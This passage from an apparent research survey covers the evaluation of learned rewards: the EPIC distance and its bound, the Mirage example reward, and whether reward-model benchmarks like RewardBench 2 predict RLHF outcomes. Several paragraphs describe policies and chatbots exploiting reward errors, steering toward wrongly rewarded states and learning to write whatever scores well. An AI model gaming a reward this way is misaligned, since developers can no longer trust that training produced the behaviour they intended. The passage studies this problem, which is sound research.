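| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The two adversarial rows are the clearest evidence against judging a reward by the policy that comes with it. Both policies performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, which would be enough for an engineer who only wanted a policy. But new policies trained on the same rewards failed, even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable along the paths the first policies took but wrong elsewhere, where a new policy starts out.

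EPIC distance predicted these failures, and Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound. Under the true reward R, the best policy for the learned reward falls short of the best possible total by at most

16K‖R‖ × (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward and K is large if either policy often takes steps that are rare in the coverage distribution. Unlike the 2004 guarantee, the bound can apply to worlds that the learner has never seen. It is loose, though. With γ at 0.99 and both K and ‖R‖ at 1, a distance of 0.01 still allows a loss of 16, when a reward of 1 at every step would add up to 100.

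The factor K matters a lot in practice. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Measured on an expert's steps, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005, because experts never go near that spot. But a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4. When the coverage distribution mixed expert steps with random ones, the distance rose to 0.40 and exposed the fault.

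A low average error gives little protection against a bad policy. If a learned reward is 10 too high in one state in ten thousand and correct in all the others, its average error is 0.001. Optimising a policy for this reward will steer it towards that state, where it may then spend all its time. The error was rare only because the people or programs that produced the data had no reason to visit that state. Gleave and colleagues conclude more generally that a test which treats the reward as a black box cannot be used to predict anything about steps it never sampled.

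EPIC also requires the true reward, and later work has used EPIC where that reward exists. For example, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it to compare rewards from an image-and-text model with known goals in simulated tasks. The distance that Skalse and Abate used in 2024 also requires the true reward.

Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes for the true reward when it is unavailable. A researcher could fit a proxy reward to a very large set of human data and measure other rewards against it. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward, a reward at distance D from the proxy is within D + ε of the true reward. Alternatively, a researcher could compare rewards learned by different methods and trust the largest group that agree. Both are useful for benchmarks. For human values, however, nobody can measure ε, and agreement is weak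 evidence if the methods share an assumption, such as that people's errors are random, because they could all make the same mistake.

### Whether reward-model benchmarks predict behaviour

Chatbot developers also want to know whether the learned reward in RLHF, called a reward model, is good before they use computing power to train with it. They usually measure this by accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Benchmarks use existing labels on the answers in place of the true reward.

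Accuracy depends on which pairs are tested. During RLHF, the reward model scores only what the chatbot currently writes in response to the developer's own prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that a benchmark's accuracy estimate may mislead if its prompts and answers differ substantially from these. The answers also change during training, because the chatbot learns to write whatever scores well. Even with a highly accurate reward, Tien and colleagues' reaching robot usually failed.

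*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models for language models on several kinds of task. Its scores were a good guide to how well a reward model works in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, but a less reliable guide to how well it works in RLHF. The paper concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, because the result also depends on the training set-up. It advises developers to copy the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model and train their own, instead of just using the top-scoring model.

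The difference between the two uses fits the pattern in the maze. Best-of-N sampling chooses among answers that the chatbot would have written anyway, so with a modest N the reward model mostly scores answers similar to those it was trained on. RLHF changes the chatbot and can push it towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

Developers can collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes, so that the test covers its current behaviour. Leike and colleagues propose a version of this in which people keep giving feedback while the agent trains. This removes the need for a known true reward, but it relies on their assumption that people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. That assumption is plausible for a parked car or a short answer, but less certain for a plan whose effects take years to appear. Leike and colleagues suggest that people would need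 help from other trained agents when outcomes are too complex to evaluate directly. The rewards of those agents would then need testing too.
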